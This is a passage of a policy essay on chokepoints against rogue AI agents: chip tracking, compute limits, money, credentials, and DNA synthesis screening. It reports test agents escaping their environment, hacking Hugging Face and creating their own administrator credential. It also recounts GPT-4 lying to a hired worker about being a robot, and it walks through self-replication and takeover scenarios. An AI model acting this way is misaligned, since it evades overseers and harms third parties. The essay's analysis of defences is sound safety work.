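A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signal quickly. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip whose reply arrives within two thousandths must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. A chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 thousandths of a second to answer a station in Singapore. The method works only if nobody but the chip can sign the reply. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to identify the country in most cases.

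In 2026, people disagreed about whether the industry could do this soon. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

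Nvidia then took a partial step voluntarily, saying on 30 November that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets an operator show US auditors where its processors are. UDN's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, a Taiwanese news report, explains that the software runs on the customer's servers and is neither a locator inside the chip nor a remote off-switch. The software covered just over 100,000 processors at the time, a small fraction of those in use.

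By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills that would restrict chip sales to China and the sale of chipmaking machines. None had yet become law. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose the method, and periodic audits are one option. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits have to be random or at very short notice, since otherwise the owner can move things before the auditors arrive. Rehman also criticises the one-year deadline for imposing the requirement.

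Location tracking is a weak guard against an AI agent, because the agent doesn't need to move a chip across a border. It can rent the chip where it is, or break into the company that owns it. Tracking would matter in an emergency, though, because authorities can't shut down chips they can't find.

### How a compute threshold decays

A limit on the number of chips gets weaker as software improves, even if nobody smuggles or rents anything. Suppose a training run needs 10,000 chips today, and that better algorithms divide the compute needed for the same result by a factor g every year. After t years the run needs

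10,000 / gᵗ

chips of the same type for the same length of time.

| Improvement per year | Chips after two years | Chips after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | about 1,110 | about 370 |
| 6 times | about 280 | about 46 |

If the number of chips the run needs falls by a factor of 3 each year, it drops below the US threshold of 760 after about two years and four months. At a factor of 6, this takes about 17 months. BIS did not write its rule to stop runs like this one, but the same decline would eventually bring the run under any fixed limit.

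An adversary can also run fewer chips for longer. If the original run took three months, it used 30,000 chip-months, and 760 chips running for a year provide 9,120. The compute needed then has to fall only by a factor of 3.3, which takes about 13 months at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one.

The published estimates of g are very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which Barnett and colleagues cite, estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly factor of about 2.8 (range 1.8 to 5.3). Across this range, the 10,000-chip run would need between 68 and 1,680 chips after three years. The estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and later progress may have been faster or slower. Some improvements may also work well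 only in large runs, in which case the smallest numbers in the table are too low.

So a regulator who wants a limit to last three years has to choose between numbers that differ by a factor of 25. A limit set for the fast case would cover many ordinary companies, while one set for the slow case might fail within months. Regulators could lower the limit every year, but each cut would cover more lawful customers.

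Spreading a run across many sites also weakens the threshold, because no single site has to look large. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several sites in 2023. The new US rule accounts for this by adding up the compute in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A run over the ordinary internet, on computers that belong to different people, is a harder case. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-weight model that way, using up to 112 H100s at a time on three continents. The model was a hundredth of the size of Kimi K2. This is evidence that the method works, but not that it works at the frontier, where slow connections between sites are a bigger handicap.

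### Models that anyone can download

An agent doesn't have to train a model if someone else has published one. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, a guard on training protects against a given ability for about four months after it appears in a leading model. Publication is therefore a quicker way around the guard than training in the worked example, where a limit of 760 chips lasts between 17 and 28 months.

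The four-month lag is approximate because it is an average based on benchmarks, and an open model that matches a closed one on a test may do worse on long real-world tasks. The lag also depends partly on compute, since many of the leading open models come from Chinese companies that train on rented or restricted chips. ChinaTalk's headline estimate is that the fight over remote access is worth six months of AI lead. Even if all six months were added to the lag for open models, the delay would be less than a year.

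Governments could also restrict the release of model weights. The US gave up one such control when the November rule formally removed a January 2025 export-control category for weights, though that category had never applied to openly published models. Singh reports that US policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open models, but a ban could not delete copies that people have already downloaded.

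### Outnumbered by lawful users

The best reply is that an agent with a little compute would face many others with much more. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them, and the same should hold for a rogue system. Going by ChinaTalk's estimates, China alone has about 3.6 million H100s' worth of compute suitable for frontier training. An agent with 760 H100s would have about 1/4,700 of that, and one with 10,000 would have 1/360. If the agent was running on downloaded weights, lawful users would also have better models. They could use their compute and models to find and repair software flaws before the agent exploited them, or to search for the agent.

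On this view, a guard can be useful without stopping every copy. If it limits an agent to 16 chips, or even 760, the agent can't become the huge workforce that some takeover stories require or do research as fast as the companies it is competing with. Because lawful users keep adding compute, a rogue system with a fixed number of chips would fall further behind each year.

The reply works best when the outcome depends on how much work each side does, which is not true of every plan. An attacker needs only one serious flaw in a computer network, so the defender has to fix them all. Persuading a head of government depends more on finding the right message than on sending a million copies. With an engineered disease, more compute might help defenders design a vaccine quickly, but they would still have to manufacture it and get it to billions of people. Most lawful chips are also being used to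 serve customers, so they protect nobody until their owners realise there is a threat and agree to use them against it.

The reply also assumes that the agent is outside the large clusters. But an agent that an AI company runs for its own research is already inside one, and its copies may run as part of the company's ordinary workload. Export officials would see nothing unusual, because the chips would be at their licensed location and the customer would be their lawful owner.

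## Money and credentials as chokepoints

An AI agent that can't run inside a company's cluster would have to rent chips, which normally takes an account and a way to pay. Money and credentials are both records on an institution's computers. A bank balance is a number in the bank's ledger, and a transfer lowers one number and raises another. A password works because a server compares it with a stored record. Banks, platforms such as cloud companies, and identity providers (services that vouch for users to other systems) keep these records, so they are the guards.

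Money and credentials are easier to steal than uranium. An intruder can sometimes take money by breaking into a bank's computers, but can't get uranium by breaking into an enrichment plant's. An agent that is good at deception or computer intrusion can therefore attack whoever guards these resources instead of looking for another supplier.

People have used stolen credentials to take money many times. In 2016 thieves used the credentials of Bangladesh's central bank to send payment orders worth nearly $1 billion over SWIFT to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank held back most of them, but $81 million reached the Philippines, and Bangladesh has recovered only a small part of it. The New York bank processed the payments that went through as it normally would, because the orders carried the right credentials and appeared to come from a customer it knew.

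### Checking customers and freezing funds

Know-your-customer rules require a supplier to establish who a customer is before serving them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, writes the rule that most countries follow. Its Caribbean counterpart publishes the text as CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, which says that a bank that suspects laundering should normally identify both the customer and the "beneficial owner", the individual who ultimately owns or controls the customer. Suspicion overrides any exemption, including the one under which banks may skip the check on one-off transactions below 15,000 dollars or euros.

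An agent acting alone has no beneficial owner to name. It would have to invent a person, use a real person's identity without consent, or find somebody willing to be the customer. A careful check can catch an invented person and sometimes a stolen identity, but it does little to stop a willing partner, whose identity is real. Banks also check identity mainly when an account opens, so an agent that takes over an old account gets one whose owner has already passed. The rule requires banks to re-examine existing customers according to risk, which helps only if the new behaviour looks risky.

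A freeze blocks withdrawals from an account while leaving the balance in place. A bank can impose one because it keeps the ledger. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which were mostly entries on the books of institutions under their authority. Those governments could not freeze the gold that Russia kept in its own vaults.

A large advantage of freezing an AI system's account is that nobody has to find the agent or switch it off. If a thousand copies share one account, a single freeze cuts them all off from its money. But someone must first connect the account with the wrongdoing, and by then the money has often moved. FATF (2025) rated more than 80% of jurisdictions as low or moderate in effectiveness at recovering criminal assets. Interpol and the United Nations estimate that governments confiscate less than 1% of criminal proceeds,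 according to The Royal Gazette, a newspaper in Bermuda. These figures understate what financial controls achieve, because they leave out the payments that banks refuse and the crimes that checks deter. But they suggest that money is rarely recovered once it gets past the first check.

### Earning, fraud and theft

An agent can earn money honestly, trick people into sending it, or steal it. The sums that agents have earned are mostly small. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) cites a developer whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. The best-known exception is Terminal of Truths, a chatbot to which someone gave a cryptocurrency wallet. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) reports that the chatbot promoted a joke currency it held until the holding was worth more than $1 million. That gain depended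 on a speculative craze. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that most of the chatbot's imitators also depend on issuing joke currencies, so a change in one platform's policy could ruin them.

Agents also lose money. Marino and Juels describe one that tried to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, and another that an attacker tricked into handing over $100,000. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional, his newsletter on AI policy, that honest work may never pay agents well. If thousands of agents compete for the same online jobs, they will push pay down to the cost of running them. Ball expects many agents to turn to crime because its margins are sometimes higher.

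Human criminals already make a lot of money from fraud. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI for 2024, about $13.7 billion of it from fraud. AI tools have helped with some of it. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants were fakes made to look like senior colleagues. The guard was an employee with permission to make payments, and to the bank, the transfer looked like an ordinary instruction from a legitimate customer.

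Cryptocurrency theft produces the largest single hauls. Thieves stole more than $3.4 billion in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures reported in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025). North Korea took about 59% of it, or $2 billion. One theft, from the exchange Bybit in February, came to $1.5 billion, 44% of the year's total. Bybit's staff approved the transfer because the thieves had tampered with the software that showed staff what they were signing.

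Losses have been smaller in 2026, but attacks have been more frequent. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that thieves took more than $1 billion in the first six months, nearly $600 million of it for North Korea. The security firm Blockaid, which supplied the figures, verified more attacks in those six months than in all of 2025 and predicts that attacks involving AI will increase.

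To compare these sums with what an agent might need, suppose that an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year.

| Source of money | Amount | H100 chips it would rent for a year |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's blog posts, at the claimed rate | $10,400 a year | Less than 1 |
| Deception of the Arup employee | About $25 million | About 1,400 |
| Theft from Bybit | $1.5 billion | About 86,000 |

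The 16 chips that run one copy of a trillion-weight model would cost about $280,000 a year. The blogging agent would earn less than 4% of that, while the money stolen from Bybit would pay for a cluster large enough to train a leading model. This comparison overstates what the thieves could buy, since launderers take a share and a cloud company would still have to accept the customer. Most attacks yield far less than the Bybit theft, but an agent that can keep trying needs only one success on that scale.

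### A wallet without a bank

Cryptocurrency replaces the bank's private ledger with a public one, and thousands of computers keep copies of it. The ledger assigns coins to addresses instead of named people. Each address has a matching secret key, and the network accepts a transfer if it is signed with that key. Nobody approves customers, so nobody can turn one away. Blocking a transfer would require controlling most of the network.

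Marino and Juels describe the banking system as a chokepoint because ordinary money generally has to pass through an institution that can monitor, halt or freeze it. Blockchains are public ledgers designed to remove that control. Mistaken payments on a blockchain are also permanent, whereas a bank can often reverse them. The closest physical comparison is Russia's gold, which was safe because Russia held it, though an agent can spend coins from anywhere over the internet, unlike gold.

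Guards can still seize an agent's cryptocurrency if they get the key to its wallet. The FBI recovered much of the Colonial Pipeline ransom this way. An agent has to keep its key on some computer, and if that computer belongs to a cloud company, the company or the police might be able to copy the key. Marino and Juels note that some projects already run agents inside sealed hardware that hides its contents from the machine's owner, which would make copying the key much harder.

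A self-held wallet also meets guards whenever its owner wants to turn the coins into something else.

| Guard | What the guard can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange that swaps coins for ordinary money | Identify customers, freeze balances, answer police requests | Some exchanges check badly or operate where nobody enforces the rules |
| Company that holds keys for its customers | Freeze or close the account | Users can hold their own keys instead |
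| Stablecoin issuer | Stop its coins from moving out of a given address | It has to know which address to block, and can block only its own coins |
| Merchant, such as a cloud company | Ask who the customer is and refuse the sale | Some already accept cryptocurrency with few questions |

A stablecoin is a digital coin that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. *FATF targets stablecoin wallets* (Poddar, 2026) summarises a report from the task force in which stablecoins made up 84% of the volume of illicit cryptocurrency transactions. So criminals mostly use the kind of cryptocurrency that a company can freeze, and they evidently don't expect issuers to find them in time. Illicit activity was less than 1% of all cryptocurrency transactions, so a guard looking for a criminal payment has to pick it out from a hundred or more lawful ones.

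Transfers made directly between two self-held wallets bypass the companies that check payments. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) covers the risk from these transfers and recommends stronger controls by governments and companies. In a later 2026 update, FATF still listed self-held wallets and offshore providers among the risks to address. It also cited a Spanish police operation against an investment-fraud network to show how useful freezing and seizing assets can be.

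Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Investigators could follow most of the coins stolen from Bybit on the public ledger, but two months after the theft, the company's chief executive said less than 4% of the money was frozen.

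That leaves merchants as the most promising checkpoint for an AI agent, which may want only servers and access to a model and could pay for both in cryptocurrency without using an exchange. A cloud company that checks its customers would still see the agent's request however it paid, so controls on money work best where they merge with controls on compute.

### Agents that pay their own way

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and can plan, decide and act through digital interfaces without continuing human participation. It must be able to work without live human oversight, get and spend money without a fixed sponsor, move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and change its behaviour when conditions change.

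Three mechanisms would produce these properties. The agent earns more than it spends, uses the surplus to set up copies of itself on other servers, and revises its own tools and strategies when they stop working. Qu and colleagues arrange the path to full independence in four levels:

- At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing power and the money. Withdrawing the credentials stops the agent.
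- At level 2, the agent holds its own funds and covers its own costs. It still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to an identity, which the paper calls a "choke point".
- At level 3, the agent can start new copies on other servers, so losing one server no longer ends it.
- At level 4, it can also adapt when platforms change their rules or take measures against it.

The condition for level 2 is that expected revenue is at least equal to running costs:

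E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

The costs are, in order, running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite the model developer MiniMax, which reports a running cost of about a dollar an hour in some configurations. That is about $168 a week, which would leave about $32 of the blogging agent's $200 for the other costs. The hourly rate and the $200 both come from people with a product or a story to promote, and they describe different systems. An agent would need about $5,400 a week, at the rental price used above, to run a trillion-weight model on 16 chips it rented itself, beyond the reach of a model provider.

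The condition for level 3 is a race. The agent's line survives if it starts new copies faster than guards remove them:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown.

How fast an agent can copy itself depends on how much its copies earn. If each copy has $32 a week left after expenses and a new copy costs $100 to set up, each copy can start another about every three weeks. Guards who find and close copies in less than three weeks on average will drive the population down. At $320 a week, they have about two days. Even a partial cut in an agent's income therefore gives the people searching for its servers more time. This does not hold if the agent steals a large sum, which could pay for thousands of copies at once.

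Qu and colleagues name several barriers. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, even leading agents completed only about 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. That result dates from October 2025, and models have improved a lot since. No standard test measures an agent's earnings and costs together, so nobody knows how close agents are to breaking even. Errors also build up over long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Agents that modify themselves can also break abilities that used to work.

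ITWeb, a South African technology news site, argues that these barriers matter less than they seem, since a company could buy each part of a self-sovereign agent today and is four procurement decisions away from having one. But buying a wallet and a server does not make an agent profitable. Qu and colleagues say no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet because earning money is difficult. They expect this to delay such agents but not prevent them, since an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work.

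Qu and colleagues also reply to the view that cloud companies, platforms and governments can stop such agents. They argue that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries and hold money that no institution controls. This is a large concession, since controls that keep self-funding agents rare would hold back any plan that needs a large workforce of copies. They answer that rare systems can still matter, like early malware, which did lasting damage despite being rare.

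Ball reports having met people, some of them quite wealthy, who say they intend to release self-sovereign agents. Such a person could open an agent's first accounts in their own name and pass every identity check, so the agent could get started before any guard had a reason to object.

One remedy Qu and colleagues consider is a limited legal status for agents, which would let a court fine an agent, require it to carry insurance or post a bond, and seize its assets. People who deploy or profit from the agent would also remain liable. But the paper also describes wallets that nobody can disable, which would make seizure difficult. Seizure could work for a bond already held by a third party, or for coins held by a company that obeys the court, but an agent that has escaped its makers has little reason to leave money in either place.

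### Trusted jobs under false names

For years, North Korea has used false identities to hide the nationality of thousands of its computer workers and place them in remote jobs at foreign companies. The US government warned in 2022 that some earned up to $300,000 a year, and United Nations investigators estimated in 2024 that the programme brought in between $250 million and $600 million a year. Most of the money goes to the North Korean state, which international sanctions have cut off from much of the banking system.

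In the largest case American prosecutors have completed, a court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The US Justice Department said the scheme she assisted used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, placed workers at 309 US companies and generated more than $17 million. In June 2025 the department announced action against other schemes, which had used more than 80 identities to get jobs at over 100 US companies. Investigators searched 29 suspected sites in 16 states.

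Some workers collected a salary and also used the access their jobs gave them. One reached data on export-controlled military technology at a Californian defence contractor. Prosecutors say that others, hired as developers by an Atlanta company and a Serbian one, used the credentials from those jobs to take cryptocurrency worth more than $900,000.

In July 2024 KnowBe4, which sells security training, said it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because the worker had used a real American's identity. The company noticed suspicious activity on the worker's new laptop almost at once, cut off access, and said it had lost no data.

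The official figures count only the schemes that investigators found, so they can't show what share of false applicants employers catch. They do show that a genuine credential can belong to someone other than the person using it. An agent would find some parts of this easier than the workers did, because it could apply for many jobs at once, work at any hour and write in any style. At the rental price used earlier, $17 million would rent about 970 chips for a year.

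But the workers needed help that an agent would also need. Employers posted laptops to American addresses, where accomplices like Chapman had to receive them and keep them running. Investigators could search those homes and stop the scheme there. Requiring new staff to collect a computer in person and show an identity document adds a check on physical presence, which is much harder for software to pass than a check on credentials alone.

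### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for their ability to attack computer systems got out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running with reduced safeguards and took actions that went against the goals of their tasks. They used stolen credentials, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026). ITWeb reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test attacked Hugging Face.

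According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, but they kept working against OpenAI's systems until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began shutting down the runs.

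Credentials did not stop the agents at either company. But the agents bought no compute and did not copy themselves, so they kept running on OpenAI's hardware, where the company could switch them off.

ITWeb reports that the agents used computing power nobody had given them, including Hugging Face's servers, although someone else was paying for every machine.

Several specialists blame the testers more than the models. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the test environment's security was "extremely lax" and that the agents did what their training had rewarded. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on a risk council at OpenAI, called the break-in an example of negligence. The record supports their criticism. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and the staff on duty decided to let the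 test continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

OpenAI had switched off its usual production protections for the test. According to OpenAI's own measurements, reported by ITWeb, those protections cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted OpenAI's security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

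This is a good reason not to treat the incident as proof that credentials can't protect anything, but it is less reassuring about the future. OpenAI had the staff, the tools and a strong incentive to prevent the break-in, and it still overlooked the warnings. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during tests. A hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk when a company runs thousands of agents.

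Specialists also disagree about what the agents could have done next. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that the best current models need massive data centres just to run, and that few places could host an escaped copy. That may be true of the largest models, but the trillion-weight model fits on 16 chips, and many ordinary companies could host it without noticing much difference.

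### Stronger credentials and their limits

A stolen password or access key works as long as the institution accepts it, so many security teams replace long-lived keys with ones that expire in minutes or hours. Expiry also helps against keys forgotten in old files. ITWeb suggests that company boards ask which of their AI agents hold credentials that outlive the person who created them.

Keys that expire quickly may not stop a fast adversary. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken over roughly two and a half days. At that rate of nearly 300 an hour, a key that expired after an hour could still have been used for hundreds of actions. Expiry doesn't help at all if the intruder gets the key that issues the others. Axios reports that during a separate test run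 at OpenAI on 19 July, a model found signing-key material from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself.

A hardware-bound credential is a secret key stored in a chip that never releases it. The chip can be in a phone or in a security key carried on a keyring. When the user logs in, the device signs a fresh message from the website, and the website checks the signature. A thief can't copy the key, and an imitation website can't get a signature that the real one would accept. Google said in 2018 that it knew of no successful phishing attack on the work accounts of its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring such keys in 2017.

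The method protects little beyond the login. Someone who controls the computer after the owner has logged in can act as the owner, and a support desk that replaces lost keys over the telephone can be deceived in the same way as before. Much of the traffic between servers also involves no person who could touch a key. Chapman's laptops would have passed a hardware test, since each belonged to the employer. The test also detects nothing when an owner has given an agent its own payment account or access rights.

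Qu and colleagues suggest that sensitive services check that a human holds each account, without necessarily identifying that person. The simplest checks are CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask visitors to pick out traffic lights or read distorted text, but image-recognition programs now solve many of them as well as people do. In a stronger version, a government or another trusted body would give each person a single credential. Cryptography would let holders prove they have one without revealing their names, and a website could limit each credential to one account.

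US regulators already accept that banks may use government-issued digital credentials to verify customers, according to a headline from AMLP Forum, a group for anti-money-laundering professionals. Such a credential is harder to forge than a photograph of a passport. Limiting each person to one credential would also make it harder for an agent to pose as ten customers to stay under a threshold, because it would need ten people's credentials.

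A credential proves that a human exists and once received it, but not that the human is at the keyboard. Someone short of money may rent theirs out, and it would not be impossible to find ten people who would. An agent could also deceive or break into the body that issues the credentials, which would expose every service that relied on it at once. Requiring credentials everywhere would shut out people without identity papers, and might let governments or companies track everyone else if the designers protected privacy badly.

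An early test showed how little it can take for an AI to get a person's help. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside researchers tested whether it could acquire resources, and helped it with some of the steps. The model hired a worker through an online marketplace to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, partly as a joke, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

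## Physical action as a chokepoint

GPT-4 needed a hired worker to get past an on-screen puzzle. An AI system that had to mix two liquids or repair a power line would need more help, because software can affect the physical world only through a machine or a person.

An agent that nobody has put in charge of anything can get physical work done in three ways.

| Means | Who could refuse | Why they might not |
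|---|---|---|
| People whom the agent pays or persuades | The person, or a marketplace that arranges the job | The task looks harmless |
| Laboratories and factories that take orders | The supplier | The order looks like any other |
| Machines that the agent reaches through a network | The operator | The command carries a valid credential |

Hired people are the most versatile, since they can collect a parcel, drive it across town and figure out how to open it. They can also become suspicious, but they may have no reason to. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur's airport. Both said they thought they were taking part in a television prank, and no court convicted either of murder. Whoever recruited them still needed the nerve agent, which takes a laboratory and trained chemists to make. A guard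 on the material could have stopped the plot even if the women suspected nothing.

Machines on a network can do only what their builders equipped them to do. In December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. Intruders would find it harder to make a factory produce something new. *Contra EY* (2022), a LessWrong essay disputing Eliezer Yudkowsky's views, quotes a commenter who says that even highly automated factories make only the products they were set up for and need physical adjustments to make others. The commenter adds that these factories rely on people to load materials, move work between production lines, and test or assemble the results.

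Some laboratories, however, make new things to order for customers they never meet. The best-known story of an AI takeover depends on them.

### An attack by mail order

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that very capable AI would kill everyone. It describes a scenario in which an AI with internet access emails genetic sequences to a company that makes biological material to order. The AI pays or persuades someone who doesn't know the customer is an AI to combine what arrives. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. These machines spread around the world and kill everyone at once.

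Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a sufficiently capable system could do at least this much and would probably find something better. Showing that the plan would fail doesn't show that every plan would. It is a useful test case for guards because it needs so little from the outside world, only a connection, a supplier and a helper. It assumes that:

- the agent can place and pay for orders without anyone discovering what it is
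- the supplier doesn't recognise the order as dangerous
- the helper combines the materials correctly and doesn't ask awkward questions
- the design works without trial and error, although nobody has built anything like it
- the product can make everything else it needs, with no factory or further deliveries
- nobody notices in time to respond

*Contra EY* concentrates on the most demanding assumption, success without trial and error. The essay argues that engineers finish projects quickly only when they can build on decades of earlier work. Moderna made its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after researchers sequenced the virus, but the technology behind it was already 36 years old. The Wright brothers, who had little to build on, took four years to make a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. A self-copying molecular machine would have even less earlier work to build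 on. An AI would need people to run its experiments, so the essay expects it to spend at least 30 years on the work before robots could replace human labour in its supply chains.

That figure is hard to defend. The historical intervals include long periods when few people were working on the problem. The essay counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but physicists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima. An AI could also run many experiments at once if it had the laboratories. The argument that an AI would need experiments at all is stronger.

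Yudkowsky notes that critics once doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that they said so less often after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely did it. *Contra EY* replies that AlphaFold 2 gave only one stable shape per protein and could not handle large groups of proteins or the other molecules attached to them. DeepMind removed part of that limit in 2024 with AlphaFold 3, which predicts many such combinations, so the gaps in current software may not be permanent. Still, predicting the shape of a molecule is much easier than designing a working machine out of many molecules. Simulations also depend on measurements, and some published measurements are wrong. An AI that couldn't run experiments would have trouble knowing which ones.

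AI can now design genomes for working viruses, but finding the designs that work still takes a lot of testing. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from Stanford and the Arc Institute, published in *Science* in August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers tested about 300 designs, so roughly one in twenty worked, and they started from a virus that already exists in nature.

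An agent could try to make up for a low success rate by ordering many designs at once. If each has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

If an agent places 100 orders and each has a 5% chance of alerting someone, the chance that all of them pass unnoticed is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes the orders are independent, but a flaw in a supplier's checks could affect all of them. Even so, guards have many more chances to catch an agent that needs trial and error than one that succeeds at the first attempt.

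### Screening orders for DNA

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence as text to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, to screen an order, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. The article calls these suppliers one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge of biology and the ability to use it.

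The check on the sequence requires foresight, because the database has to contain the danger or something similar. A machine like Yudkowsky's might resemble nothing in it. The check on the customer doesn't share this weakness, but suppliers don't apply it equally to everyone. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards agree on verifying every customer's identity, but require a check on the customer's legitimacy and the purpose of the order only when the order includes a "sequence of concern".

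Many DNA suppliers screen orders by choice. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has a common protocol for its members. Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier and wants binding rules, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, so a company that skips it may win business from those that screen.

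Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes growing political support for such rules in the United States. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA makers, signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. Its co-organisers announced it in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). As ChinaTalk's article points out, AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that mostly burdens others. The DNA makers, however, would bear the cost themselves.

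### What the law requires

The American rules have changed twice in three years. A 2024 federal framework would have required researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the first stage, planned for April 2025, covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), and that a second stage would have lowered the limit to 50. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

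The replacement came on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, explains that it will take full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

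- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The new policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. They could turn a few suppliers into thousands, because owners don't need to order DNA. The policy requires synthesisers to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This builds the check into the machine, much like the proposed locks on AI chips. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

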